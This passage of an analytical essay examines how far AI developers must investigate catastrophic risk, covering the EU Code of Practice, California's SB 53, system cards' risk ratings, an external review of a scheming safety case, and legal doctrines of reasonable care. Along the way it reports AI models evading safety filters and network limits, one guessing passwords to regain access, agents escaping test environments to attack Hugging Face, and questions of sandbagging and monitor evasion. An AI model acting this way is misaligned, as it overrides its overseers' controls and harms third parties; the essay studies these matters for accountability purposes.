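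The mathematics starts from a model that insurers often use, in which disasters happen at random at some average rate and cause losses of varying size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, if disasters that cost an average of $500 billion happen once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is $500 million a year. But if the underwriters' scenarios cover only half of the danger, the true figure is $1 billion a year, however carefully they judge those scenarios.

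People often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the underwriters independent of the scenario writers, which should help. They expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But the underwriters would have no claims records for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the underwriters' figures guesses. Nobody can tell when the list of scenarios is complete, either.

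The scenarios could be useful even without good probabilities, because each one gives people something to check. For example, a scenario in which one of Anthropic's hacking exercises went wrong could easily have begun with an unexpected internet connection, and someone could have tested for that connection without estimating how likely it was.

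## What rules require developers to find out, and what they report

By signing the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, some AI developers have already agreed to write out possible disasters and look for evidence about each one, much as Carpenter and colleagues suggest. The code's safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published in July 2025, sets out what signatories must do and is in effect a written duty of inquiry.

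The chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. Before releasing one, a developer must always examine four dangers: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also search for other serious risks to public health, safety, rights and society.

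### Where developers have to look

Measure 3.1 of the Code tells developers to gather information from sources other than their own model. Suggested methods include searching the web, reading the scientific literature, studying records of past incidents, and interviewing experts and members of the public. The search should be wider and deeper when the danger is greater.

Under Measure 3.2, developers must test the model using methods that are at least "state of the art". Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour nobody thought to ask about. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers accept among themselves as the best. The state of the art goes further, because it is the forefront of research. This partly answers Simion's worry about standards based on what people expect. If every company dropped an expensive test, best practice might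 decline, but the test would still be part of the state of the art.

Measure 3.3 requires developers to model how each danger could lead to harm, which they can't learn by counting failures in tests.

The developer must then estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Measure 3.4 allows it to give a range of percentages and a range of damages in euros, or just a single word such as "moderate". A developer can therefore gather all the evidence the Code requires and still publish a conclusion that nobody can check against what later happens.

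Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor how the model behaves in use after release, for example through user feedback, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws. They must also give enough independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Without this limit, a developer could let researchers look for evidence and then keep their findings secret.

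### How hard they have to look

An appendix to the Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to avoid underestimating the model and to stop it from deliberately underperforming. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it tools like those it will have in real use. If a criminal group could afford to let a model work for 30 million tokens, a test that stops at 1 million doesn't meet this standard.

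Testers also need time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, as an example rather than a fixed minimum. Testers need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can check whether a software bug or a refusal by the model has lowered the score.

Developers must also have independent outsiders test the model. If a developer starts looking early and, for example, holds a public call for 20 business days, but still can't find a qualified outsider, it may proceed without one. But it must explain this in its report and count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

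Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for poor elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers might get round. Each developer chooses the size of its margin and has to justify it.

In the release example, suppose that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, so release makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%. Without a margin, the developer can skip the test and release its model at an estimated risk of 0.1%. If it divides the limit by three to allow for missing evidence, the new limit is about 0.067%. The untested model is then too risky to release, but a clear test result would lower the estimate to 0.023% and permit release, so the developer has a reason to run the test. Dividing the limit by only 1.5 would lower it to about 0.13%, and the developer could still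 release the model untested.

In practice, most limits under the Code concern models' abilities. A developer has to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. A safety margin may mean adding safeguards before the model's scores reach the next level. Because this margin is a rule for making decisions, a developer that added it to its risk estimate without saying so would exaggerate the danger. It should publish both the estimate and the margin.

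### Reports, updates and exemptions

Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The report must include all test results that bear on the risks and explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers. Requiring all the results should prevent a developer from running a test five times and reporting only the run that the model passed.

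The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, plus any transcript that made an important difference to its conclusions. Five samples let an official see what a test looked like, but they are too few to reliably find rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one transcript out of 100, five random transcripts have only about a 5% chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more.

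A developer must say what foreseeable conditions would undermine its case for release. This amounts to reporting how resilient its conclusions are, and to which kinds of evidence. It must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model gets new tools or more computing time, or if a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss. A major advance in testing methods can also require an update. For their most capable models, developers must usually send a new report at least every six months.

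Deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's January 2026 break-in went unnoticed until August, so this kind of deadline would not have started running for about seven months. To guard against such delays, the Code also requires developers to keep looking for incidents and to record relevant information before they know anything has gone wrong.

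The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers must publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercial secrets from them. So a developer could tell the AI Office that it had not run a test and still leave the public with the impression that it had.

The Code also exempts developers from using outside evaluators, providing six-monthly updates and publishing a summary when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different route to disaster, its scores on quick benchmarks are no higher, and the developer knows of no other difference likely to add materially to the risk. Negligible differences in scores don't count, nor do small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

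The exemption avoids wastefully repeating months of testing on a slightly weaker model. It depends partly on the developer not knowing of any important difference between the models, so a company that investigates less may find it easier to claim. The earlier model may also have had little scrutiny. If it was on the market before the Code appeared, it can serve as the point of comparison without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the earlier model later loses this status, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or do the work it skipped.

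Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Signing is one way to demonstrate compliance, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission could not fine companies under this part of the Act until August 2026, so it has had little time to show what it will accept as an adequate search.

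### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments and say how much they involved outside evaluators.

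SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how hard its testers must try. It does require developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that promises to run a test has a legal duty to run it. That duty gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, and a company whose framework promises only a little testing could comply by doing that testing and describing it accurately.

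New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can discover that a company never ran a test it described, which readers of the company's report usually can't. Whether audits lead to more testing depends on what the auditor checks. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little can pass easily.

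Of these rules, the EU Code specifies most fully what evidence developers should seek and how hard they should look. The state laws mostly require developers to describe what they did, or to let someone check the description. Disclosure can still encourage testing, because a company may not want to admit skipping a test its competitors ran. Strict rules in one place may also affect practice elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, uses a single compliance framework for both SB 53 and the EU Code.

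Most developers' commitments began as their own policies. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. They also found limited evidence about how well safeguards work in real use, partly because companies release new models so quickly. According to developers' own figures, attackers who hid instructions in the material a model reads could get past its defences about half the time, given ten attempts. A developer that rates a risk as low because of its safeguards therefore needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model.

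### Anthropic's "very low" and "low" ratings

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 and rated the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low". It relied heavily on a comparison. Anthropic had already given this rating to Claude Fable 5, and it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and behaved no worse. It also had evidence about Opus 5 itself:

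- Monitoring during training found nothing more worrying than in earlier models. The most notable problem was that Opus 5 sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.
- In tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Claude Mythos Preview.
- When Anthropic's staff used the model, it occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to get into a service without permission. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. In one case, an early version that had been logged out by accident tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.
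- Anthropic found no sign that the model had deliberately failed tests, acted maliciously or evaded oversight.

Even a rate below 0.01% could mean almost 1,000 attempts in 10 million responses. Anthropic considered these attempts a minor risk because the model was trying to finish a task for a user and had no aim of its own. That is a reasonable judgement about motives, but a model can do serious harm while trying to finish a task.

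On the day it published the card, Anthropic found the three break-ins in its test records, one of them by Mythos 5. In the card, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 got round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5. The discovery made that comparison look less reassuring, although nothing about Opus 5 had changed. A developer that rates a new model against an old one relies on what it knows about the old one. Under the EU Code, a serious incident involving a similar model is a reason to reconsider the new model's report.

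Anthropic had relied on a comparison before, when it wrote no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, points this out and argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence justifies, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. The post questions whether Anthropic's measures of behaviour capture what they are meant to, and notes that the model could often tell it was being tested.

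Anthropic also used "very low" for more than one level of risk. In February 2026, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In July, it called the risk from Opus 5 "very low" too, but said it was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Anyone who read only the rating would have missed this increase. Even a rough range of probabilities would have let readers see how much Anthropic's opinion had changed.

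By September 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had investigated the break-ins and was rating the risk as "low", up from "very low" in July. The rating may have risen because Anthropic learned that its earlier models were more dangerous than it had thought, rather than because Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5. After a much wider search, the September rating may well have had more evidence behind it than the July one.

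### Tests that Anthropic skipped

Anthropic did less to assess whether Opus 5 could help people make biological weapons than it does for its most advanced models. It ran automated tests, but held no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and ran no trials comparing people with and without it. It also ran no tests dedicated to chemical weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model, so these expensive tests were unlikely to change its conclusions.

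By Good's theorem, this is in principle a good reason to skip a test. Anthropic already treats its recent models as dangerous for known biological weapons and applies safeguards, so another alarming result would have changed little. New weapons are a harder case. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below its danger threshold for these, even though the model had scored about as well as Mythos 5 in the automated tests and slightly better in some, such as a set of virology questions (0.59 versus 0.56).

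Anthropic described a small experiment to show that Mythos 5 was stronger. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 made one attempt and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different settings. One produced 17 unranked designs and dropped the requirement to distinguish the two proteins. The other produced no designs, and no output at all in the last eight hours.

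This is weak evidence about which model is better. Even if all three attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that the only success was Mythos 5's would be one in three. Anthropic also cites a general pattern of Opus 5 wasting time checking its own work. thezvi wasn't persuaded, arguing in *Claude Opus 5* that what matters is what a clever user can get out of the model, and that any clever user would step in rather than watch it sit idle for eight hours.

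The EU Code supports this objection because it calls for testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse a model. Opus 5 might still have done worse than Mythos 5 with expert help, but Anthropic would have had to test it with that help to find out.

Anthropic's evidence on whether its models can automate AI research has become harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them supposedly couldn't greatly speed up research. Opus 5 beats the best human results on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer show that it lacks this ability. Anthropic now relies mainly on its own experience with the model and on internal measures of progress, which it publishes only in part for competitive reasons.

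The Opus 5 card and the EU Code can be compared on several points:

| What the Code requires | What Anthropic reported for Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Testing versions with the fewest safeguards | It ran the biological tests on several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest scores |
| State-of-the-art elicitation, at least as good as an attacker's | It ran automated biological tests, but no sessions with experts or trials with people |
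| Independent outside evaluators, unless the model is exempt or none can be found | The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking and alignment; Anthropic ran most tests itself |
| An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words | "Very low" for misalignment |

The comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic complied, because Anthropic may give the AI Office evidence that isn't in the public system card. But a reader who has only the card can't assume that the tests missing from it took place.

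### A safety case from Google DeepMind

Rules could also require companies to make their safety case earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring one before a training run may continue. The EU Code requires only lighter tests at chosen points during training and leaves the full assessment until shortly before release. An earlier requirement would help with dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment. It would also require developers to argue that a model is safe while it is still changing.

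A safety case can itself leave out important evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The argument had two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
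- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six outside specialists then reviewed the safety case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing it, but found gaps in the evidence for both steps.

The first step depended on the claim that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. DeepMind said it based this claim on threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph observing that companies have usually stopped employees from sabotaging them.

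They also found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the usual checks, so nobody had to hide anything.

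DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included any incident costing more than $1 billion. The CrowdStrike failure meets that threshold, though Knight Capital's doesn't. Both were accidents, and a model that wanted to cause harm might have to hide its intentions for longer. The CrowdStrike failure still casts doubt on the claim that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm, and anyone who searched for past software disasters would have found it.

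The evidence for the second step was better but narrower. DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

DeepMind also listed several possible weaknesses in its argument without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. It said the case covered use inside the company, but not whether this meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The EU Code requires developers to say what would make such a case invalid. DeepMind didn't, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked.

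The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release or had written it only as research. They judged it as if a release depended on it, which is a harsh standard for a research paper. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. DeepMind may have had unpublished evidence.

The review took about four person-months, with each member working roughly one day a week for three months. Four people working full time could do the same work in about 20 business days if they could divide it up. That is little time for a company about to release a major model to spend finding out that a central claim has almost no evidence behind it.

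### Whether the people in charge understand the evidence

A company can gather good evidence and still make a bad decision if the people who approve the release don't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming more likely. Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody had thought the problem through. Now companies are in a hurry, and an AI system can produce a convincing document that nobody fully understands.

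They propose that whoever makes the decision should sign a personal statement explaining why her understanding is good enough. The statement would cover the argument for safety, the system and where people will use it, what the decision involves, and why she is choosing between these options and not others. For each, she would have to show that she can explain the reasoning in her own words, predict what would follow if some of the evidence were weaker, and find faults in the argument. She might have to defend the case without help from an AI system, or spot the mistake in a plausible argument written by one.

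The statement would list what the executive doesn't understand. For each item, she would say how well she grasps it and whether her decision depends on it. She may not know how a particular test works, and this needn't matter if she can rely on the result. But if the decision depends on something she doesn't grasp, she must learn more, give good reasons for trusting someone who does understand it, or refuse to decide.

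In the release example, an executive filling in this list would have to write down that she doesn't know what the skipped test would have found, and that her decision might depend on the result, since a flag would raise the estimate to 0.70%. The 0.1% figure alone would not have prompted her to write down either.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI system to write code for robots that work alongside people. They also applied it to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. That argument relies much more on theory than on measurements, so someone who accepts it would have to show that she understands the theory and where it might fail. The method therefore places requirements on people who give high estimates as well as those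 who give low ones.

There is little evidence so far that the method works. Barrett and colleagues showed that they could write the statements and devise tests of understanding, but nobody has taken the tests. Executives might learn to pass them with coaching, as students do, and better understanding might not change many decisions. To find out, researchers could give the tests to people who approved past releases and see whether those people could have spotted the gaps that outsiders found later.

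## Whether reasonable effort is an adequate defence

After a disaster, the executive who approved an AI model's release may say that her company made a reasonable effort to find out whether the model was dangerous. She could mean that its staff sincerely believed their estimate, that they ran the same checks as other companies, that they used the best methods available, or that they took as much care as the possible harm called for. A company can meet one of these standards and fail another.

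| Standard | What a developer has to show | The developer in the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | It believed its own estimate | Passes |
| Customary practice | It made the checks that other developers make | Passes only if others skip the test too |
| State of the art | It used the best methods known | Fails if the skipped test is one of them |
| Care in proportion to the stakes | It took every precaution worth its cost | Fails if a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and the test $125 million |

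### What California's exception excuses

California's SB 53 uses the word "reasonable" without specifying which of these standards applies. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A&O Shearman's *California Adopts Landmark AI Law* (2025) explains that "large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

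Neither ban applies if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A chief executive's personal guess about AI in general probably falls outside it, because the law concerns a developer's own models.

The law doesn't specify how much a developer must find out before making a statement. The developer in the release example could argue that only the statement has to be reasonable, and that 0.1% was reasonable because it fitted the evidence. That reading would make the legal standard something like evidentialism. The state could answer that it is unreasonable to publish a risk figure without making the checks that readers will assume were made. I think the state would have the better argument, because the developer's reading would excuse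 many of the half-truths that the word "misleading" is meant to cover. Under either reading, "the circumstances" presumably include how much time, money and access the developer had.

Legislators added the exception while debating the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among several amendments that weakened the bill, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the National Law Review, the law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

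In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage once a model was treated this way, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

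If the wording really is ambiguous, OpenAI could say that its statements about compliance were reasonable. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. Without a similar rule for safety frameworks, the exception would reward companies for writing vague ones.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53. No court has ruled on either claim, and no published decision appears to have settled what SB 53's exception requires.

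The case is still mostly about what OpenAI should have known. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its AI agents were getting out of their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

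If staff saw the warning signs and kept promising constant oversight, OpenAI can hardly claim good faith. If nobody saw them, the promise may have been sincere, and the state would have to show that OpenAI should have been watching more closely. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", which would apply in either case.

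When California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, he said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility to ensure" that they don't carry out or enable cyberattacks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). This language would leave no room for a defence of reasonable effort, because the only way to ensure that an experimental model never does harm is not to build it.

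OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His first point comes close to a defence of customary practice, which American courts have treated with suspicion for almost a century.

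### Industry custom and the state of the art

In March 1928, a gale off the coast of New Jersey sank two coal barges that tugs were towing from Virginia to New York. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner could point out that hardly any other company supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He wrote that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade do, but that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts have the last word on what care requires.

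A radio protects a barge only by giving the captain evidence about the weather, and the owner was at fault for sending out tugs that couldn't receive it. An AI developer that skips a cheap and informative test is in a similar position, even if all its competitors skip it too.

A court can easily see that a radio is worth its price, but would find it much harder to judge whether a six-week evaluation is worth $125 million. Judges who know little about AI may reasonably defer to common practice in such cases. If every lab has lost control of agents during tests, that may also show that containing them is difficult, but it doesn't show that the labs were trying hard enough.

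Custom is relevant to whether a statement misleads. If no developer runs a certain test and well-informed readers know this, a developer that doesn't mention the test does not deceive those readers, though it may still have been careless not to run it.

A developer that used the state of the art, the standard in the EU's Code, has a better defence than one that followed industry custom. European law on defective products uses a similar idea. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if the most advanced accessible knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever other manufacturers were doing. From December 2026, the revised rules explicitly cover software.

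The defence of reasonable effort could excuse a great deal in AI development, because the best tests are still poor at finding some of the most important dangers. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a developer could run every known test, know that the results don't settle whether the model is safe, release it anyway, and still claim to have made a reasonable effort. The state of the art is a good standard for judging how well a developer searched for dangers, but not for deciding what to do when no available search would have been adequate.

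### Deliberate ignorance

The US Supreme Court considered deliberate ignorance in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a rival's deep fryer. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied the design, and he found no problem. The Court held that someone counts as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Recklessness and carelessness are not enough. The Court took this principle from criminal law and applied it to patent law.

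The principle would rarely apply to estimates of catastrophe if the fact in question is that the model is dangerous. The developer in the release example puts the chance of that at only 2%. Even if its staff were certain that the test would raise a flag, they should raise it only to 14%, which few people would call very probable. But they would then know that the honest estimate of catastrophe was 0.70%. If they skipped the test to avoid reporting that figure, a court could reasonably treat them as knowing that 0.1% was misleading.

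The example of Pentalpha's lawyer also applies to outside evaluators. An evaluator's finding that nothing is wrong is good evidence only if the developer has told her what it already suspects. A developer is paying only for reassurance if it hires a respected evaluator but doesn't tell her about strange behaviour in its own logs.

### Opinions that imply an inquiry

American securities law covers sincere opinions that rest on too little investigation. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement describing its business. Omnicare, which ran pharmacies for nursing homes, wrote in its statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued too.

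In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will expect that belief to rest on a serious legal inquiry. A company that never consulted a lawyer may therefore mislead them, even if it was sincere. It is liable if it omits important facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

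The company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. In the Court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts. Investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence, so the company can say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the junior lawyer's doubts, even if he later proves right.

A developer that publishes a 0.1% estimate after skipping the obvious test resembles the company that never consulted a lawyer. A developer that ran seven good tests and got a slightly worrying result from one minor check is closer to the company whose junior lawyer had doubts. The Court also noted that a precise statement suggests a more detailed investigation. An executive who says she has 1.3 million televisions in her warehouse implies that somebody counted them, while one who says she has enough to meet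 demand does not. Similarly, an estimate of "0.1%" implies more investigation than "low".

People who sue on this basis must identify the particular facts that the company left out. The Court admits that this is "no small task" for an investor. An outsider who suspects that a developer tested too little usually doesn't know which tests it skipped.

Under the statute applied in *Omnicare*, too, reasonable effort is a defence for only some parties. The company that issues the shares is liable for a misleading registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for what they believed.

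### AI companies' share offerings

This law now matters to AI developers because they are selling shares. Anthropic published its registration statement in October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also develops AI models (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

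Once a registration statement takes effect, the rule in *Omnicare* applies to the opinions in it, but not to a system card, which is a separate document. The rule against securities fraud can cover statements outside the filing, but investors then have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Both rules protect people who buy shares, so someone who owned no shares and was injured in a catastrophe would have to rely on other law.

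Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would write this part of an offering after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, publicly gave odds of human extinction. Under *Omnicare*, Anthropic probably doesn't have to repeat each employee's estimate, and Hubinger's wasn't specifically about its models. If Anthropic said it believed the risk from its current models was low, investors would have a stronger case for being told about the tests behind that belief.

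Warning that something could happen implies much less investigation than estimating its likelihood, so a warning is much harder to attack. However, US appeals courts have held that a company may mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility after it has already happened. Anthropic's filing mentions the recent security incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Ninety-three pages of warnings can satisfy a lawyer without telling investors much about how likely the harms are.

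### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after the case of the tugs, Hand proposed a rule for deciding how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

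B < P × L.

P has to be the probability that the precaution would prevent the harm. In the release example, the test prevents a catastrophe when the model is dangerous, the test flags it, and the model would otherwise have caused one. The chance of all three is 2% × 80% × 5% = 0.08%. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the test prevents an expected loss of $400 million.

Running the test costs $125 million, mostly through delay. It also has an 11.4% chance of producing a flag, which would make the developer give up a model worth $1 billion, adding an expected $114 million. The total burden is $239 million, well below $400 million, so the developer was careless by Hand's rule.

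But this calculation uses the developer's own starting estimate that its model is 2% likely to be dangerous. Another developer with the same model and the same test might start at 0.2%. After a flag, it would think the model about 1.6% likely to be dangerous and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.079%. It would still release the model, because release stops making sense only when that chance reaches 0.2%. The test would therefore prevent nothing, and by its own figures this developer would do nothing wrong by skipping the test.

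| Starting chance that the model is dangerous | Estimated chance of catastrophe without the test | Estimate after a flag | Value of the test, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.079% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 0.19% | Nothing |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.37% | $93 million |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.70% | $286 million |
| 3% | 0.15% | 0.99% | $479 million |

The test is worth its $125 million only to someone whose initial estimate of the risk is above about 1.2%. An overconfident developer can therefore cite its low estimate to justify not testing. The formula uses that estimate to determine whether the developer should have checked it, even though the dispute was about whether the estimate was credible.

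Pessimists have the same problem. Anyone whose initial estimate of the risk is above about 16% would withhold the model even after a clear result, so the test wouldn't change their decision about release either. Two people could therefore disagree completely about a model and both conclude, by correct arithmetic, that there is no point in testing it.

Courts partly avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable person would have thought, not what the defendant thought. This works for barges because harbour operators have long experience of what happens when barges break loose. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. A court that couldn't choose between 0.2% and 2% might take the average, 1.1%. The test would then be worth about $112 million and the developer would narrowly escape blame, but a court that used a slightly different average would find the developer at fault.

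A better solution is to set the starting risk estimate before a dispute begins. A regulator could set a default for each class of model and let developers use a lower estimate only if they produced evidence for it. A developer could then no longer cite its own low estimate as a reason not to gather that evidence. The default would be partly arbitrary and open to fair criticism, but a company that wants to skip testing would not have chosen it.

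### Blame for not knowing

Philosophers ask a related question about individuals. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know the treatment is harmful, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal the benighting act, and asks whether the doctor is to blame for both that failure and the treatment, or only for the failure.

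Suppose two companies skip the same test for the same reason, but only one of their models turns out to be dangerous. If they are to blame only for skipping the test, they are equally guilty, just as Clifford judged his shipowner equally guilty whether or not the ship sank. If they are also to blame for releasing the model, one company is much guiltier than the other because of a danger neither knew about.

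Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that people are to blame for much less than we suppose. His argument goes like this:

- If someone does wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
- She is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure, such as not checking, for which she is to blame.
- If she didn't realise that she ought to check, that failure was itself due to ignorance, so the same question arises about it.
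- The questions stop only at a point where she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway.

Rosen thinks that people rarely do wrong knowingly and that it is hard to identify when they do, so we should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. On his view, a safety manager who skipped a test because she honestly thought it unimportant would be blameless, unless she had knowingly done something wrong earlier, such as ignoring training that would have taught her better.

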